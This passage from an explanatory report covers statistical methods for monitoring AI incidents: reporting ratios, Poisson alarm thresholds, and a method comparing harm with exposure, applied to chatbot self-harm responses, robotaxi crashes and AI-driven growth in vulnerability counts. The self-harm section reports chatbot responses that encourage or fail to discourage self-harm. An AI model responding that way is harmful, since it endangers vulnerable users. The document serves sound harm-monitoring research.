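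The ratio can also change even if the problem stays equally common. Suppose 50 of the 100 reports on the scan reader were about crashes, and the manufacturer fixes the bug that caused them. The next year, 30 of the product's 50 reports are about misreadings. Its ratio doubles to 12, although misreadings are as common as before. A news story about misreadings could also raise the ratio, because doctors would report more of them.

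A poor comparison group can hide a problem. Babic and colleagues found adverse event reports on AI devices, and about a third of them concerned one system for identifying microbes. If an analyst used the full set of reports as the comparison, frequent errors in another microbe-identification product might look normal.

A ratio based on only a few reports can be high by chance. Three misreadings in ten reports would also give a ratio of 6, but if the usual share is 5%, chance alone will produce three or more in ten about 1.2% of the time. An analyst who checked 500 combinations of product and problem, each with ten reports, would expect about six such results even if the true share was 5% in every combination.

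### Setting an alarm

An authority that receives reports every month can set a threshold above which it will investigate. If reports arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of receiving exactly k reports in a month:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

If λ, the average number of reports a month, is 4, the chance of 10 or more in a month is about 0.8%, so an alarm set at 10 would go off by chance about once in ten years. An authority watching 50 products with the same average would get about five false alarms a year.

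A high threshold also makes real problems easier to miss. If failures doubled and the average rose to 8 reports a month, the chance of reaching 10 in any one month would be only 28%, so the authority would wait an average of three or four months for an alarm. A lower threshold would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms.

The method fails during a burst of publicity because the reporting rate changes. If a news story tripled the share of failures that people report, the average number of reports would rise from 4 to 12, and the chance of an alarm that month would be about 76% even if the number of failures stayed the same. Publicity can also lead someone to report old events, or several people to report the same event. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* mentions this kind of duplication in notices that online platforms receive under the EU's Digital Services Act.

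Even without publicity, reports usually vary more than the Poisson formula predicts. Xu and colleagues modeled data breaches with a negative binomial distribution, which allows for this extra variation. If reports average 4 with a variance of 12, instead of the Poisson variance of 4, the chance of 10 or more rises to 7.5%, or nearly one false alarm a year for each product.

An authority can guard against these problems by merging duplicates and sorting reports by the date of the failure. It can also check whether unrelated complaints about the same product rose at the same time, which would suggest that people had become more willing to report.

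*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tries to remove the effect of publicity on deepfake incidents by using Google search interest in the word "deepfake" as a measure of attention. This adjustment is reasonable if attention rises independently of harm. But a wave of deepfakes would also make people search for the word, so the adjustment would remove part of a real increase.

### Comparing harm with exposure

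Mengesha and colleagues instead compare two periods and ask whether harm grew faster than exposure. This does not require a precise estimate of the total, but they assume that omissions cancel out if they are stable across both periods.

The analyst first writes a monitoring question with four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. The question takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" This makes the analyst decide in advance what to count and lets others repeat the work.

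The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately for each period. Mengesha and colleagues rank the evidence in four tiers:

1. A reliable source measures the quantity directly, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. The analyst combines partial sources, such as a survey and a census.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

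The change in harm per unit of exposure is then:

change in harm rate = (harm in period 2 / harm in period 1) / (exposure in period 2 / exposure in period 1)

A result below 1 means that the rate fell. Together with the direction of exposure, it places the question in one of four trajectories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating: needs urgent attention | Concentrating: needs measures for the people still affected |
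| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating: needs close monitoring | Receding: may need nothing new |

If the data cannot establish either direction, the question is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues consider this result useful because it shows what data a regulator may need to collect.

### The chatbot self-harm case

Their main example compares US chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm in 2024 and 2025. An opportunity is a conversation in which the user seeks support, and a risk event is a response that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

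Mengesha and colleagues could not answer the question from incident databases. The AI Incident Database had only two matching entries for 2024, and their software is designed to abstain if either period has fewer than three full matches. The database's 12 entries for 2025 did not give a reliable count either, because a few of them each covered many cases. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles that described general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

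Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their estimates from other sources. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to all US chatbot users in both years. For the share of bad responses, they used OpenAI's test results for successive ChatGPT models: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

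| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weekly US users that the estimates imply | About 51 million | About 154 million | × 3 |
| Conversations that sought support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

Exposure rose and the harm rate fell, so the trajectory is "mitigating", even though the number of bad responses rose.

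The researchers then tested how much the result depended on errors in their estimates. They assumed 95% confidence that each harm figure was correct to within a factor of two, and each exposure figure to within a factor of 1.5. They repeatedly drew random values reflecting this uncertainty and classified each set. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

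With these inputs, the harm rate falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14%, and barely changes in the rest. The method then moves some of the weight to "unclassifiable" because the draws differ in direction. This makes the 58.6% more cautious, but a reader could easily mistake it for the probability that the harm rate fell.

The main weakness is that the whole estimated fall in the harm rate is based on OpenAI's tests of its own models. Those tests used difficult conversations, so the 60% figure may be too high for ordinary ones. The error from applying ChatGPT's results to other companies' chatbots could also be larger for 2025, because ChatGPT's share of use had fallen to around 60% by the end of that year. The uncertainty factors allow for some error, but the researchers chose them by rough judgement.

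### Robotaxi crashes and cases without an answer

Mengesha and colleagues applied the same method to automated vehicles. NHTSA's records contained 537 matching crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The researchers estimated that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, and the classifier gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

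However, NHTSA relaxed its reporting rules in June 2025, so the two years are not fully comparable, and the calculation does not adjust for this. The new rules would have had to keep about 740 crashes out of the 2025 record to explain the entire fall, which seems unlikely given that the record contains 1,021. They could still explain some of it, so 91% is probably too high.

The method produced no answer for three other questions. One was about AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Recorded breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Many records omitted the firm's size, and nobody knows how many attacks failed. Another was about wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors. The researchers could find neither a reliable number of arrests nor recent figures for police use of the technology.

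The third was about deepfake investment scams. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but no source shows how many people criminals tried to deceive. Deliberate harms are a particular problem for the method because attackers do not publish exposure figures.

Comparing only two periods also hides changes within each one. If a faulty update doubled the failure rate in March and the company fixed it in April, the yearly totals might show a small rise or none.

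### What better searching does to a count

The claim that omissions cancel out assumes that people search equally well in both periods. Records of software security flaws in 2026 showed how quickly that can change. Researchers and companies register these flaws in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one tracker had counted 97,664 new entries for 2026 by 14 November, up from 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's count had passed 100,000 the day before.

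Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. For example, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models found 22 flaws that Mozilla fixed in one version of its Firefox browser, and that a newer model found 271 old flaws that Mozilla fixed in another. Those 271 flaws existed before anyone recorded them, so finding them raised the count even though fixing them made Firefox safer.

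Better cataloguing also raised the count. Gamblin found that 20,293 flaws entered the catalogue from January to April 2026, 46% more than experts had forecast. The main reason was that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and VulnCheck had greatly expanded their work for the catalogue. GitHub's entries rose from 785 in the same months of 2025 to 4,313, partly because it was adding flaws already listed in its own database. Flaws credited to AI were less than 1% of the total at that time.

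Gamblin and Bressers may both be right, since Gamblin's data end in April and the monthly total kept rising. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's researchers counted 5,045 new flaws in January and 10,740 in August. But nobody has measured AI's share of the increase directly. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 flaws to Anthropic by early November, about 0.5% of the year's total, and many others who use AI to find flaws may not say so.

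In the five-stage formula, AI searching raised the probability of detection, and the catalogue's expansion raised the probability of capture. Both could happen without software getting worse, though a growing amount of new code may also have added some flaws.

Garrity found that, at least by VulnCheck's count, the number of flaws that attackers use rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. Of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had used 14 (1.3%), about the same share as for all flaws. These shares may rise, because attackers often start to use a flaw months or years after it is published.

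Google's figures are less reassuring. Its researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. They think attackers may be using AI to study published patches and work out how to attack systems that have not installed them. Better searching for flaws can therefore change how much danger they pose, as well as how many are counted.

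Counts of AI failures could similarly surge as researchers use language models to search papers, court filings and complaints. If, hypothetically, use of a system grew by 20%, its failure rate stayed the same, and better searching doubled the share of failures found, recorded harm would rise to 2.4 times its previous level. Mengesha and colleagues' method would then classify the system as "escalating".

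Analysts can check whether better detection explains a rise in recorded errors by applying the new search to old material. If a 2026 tool finds twice as many errors in a sample of 2024 court filings as people found at the time, analysts should compare the 2026 figure with the new 2024 figure. This works only where the old material still exists. Published papers and court records do, but chatbot companies may have deleted old conversations.
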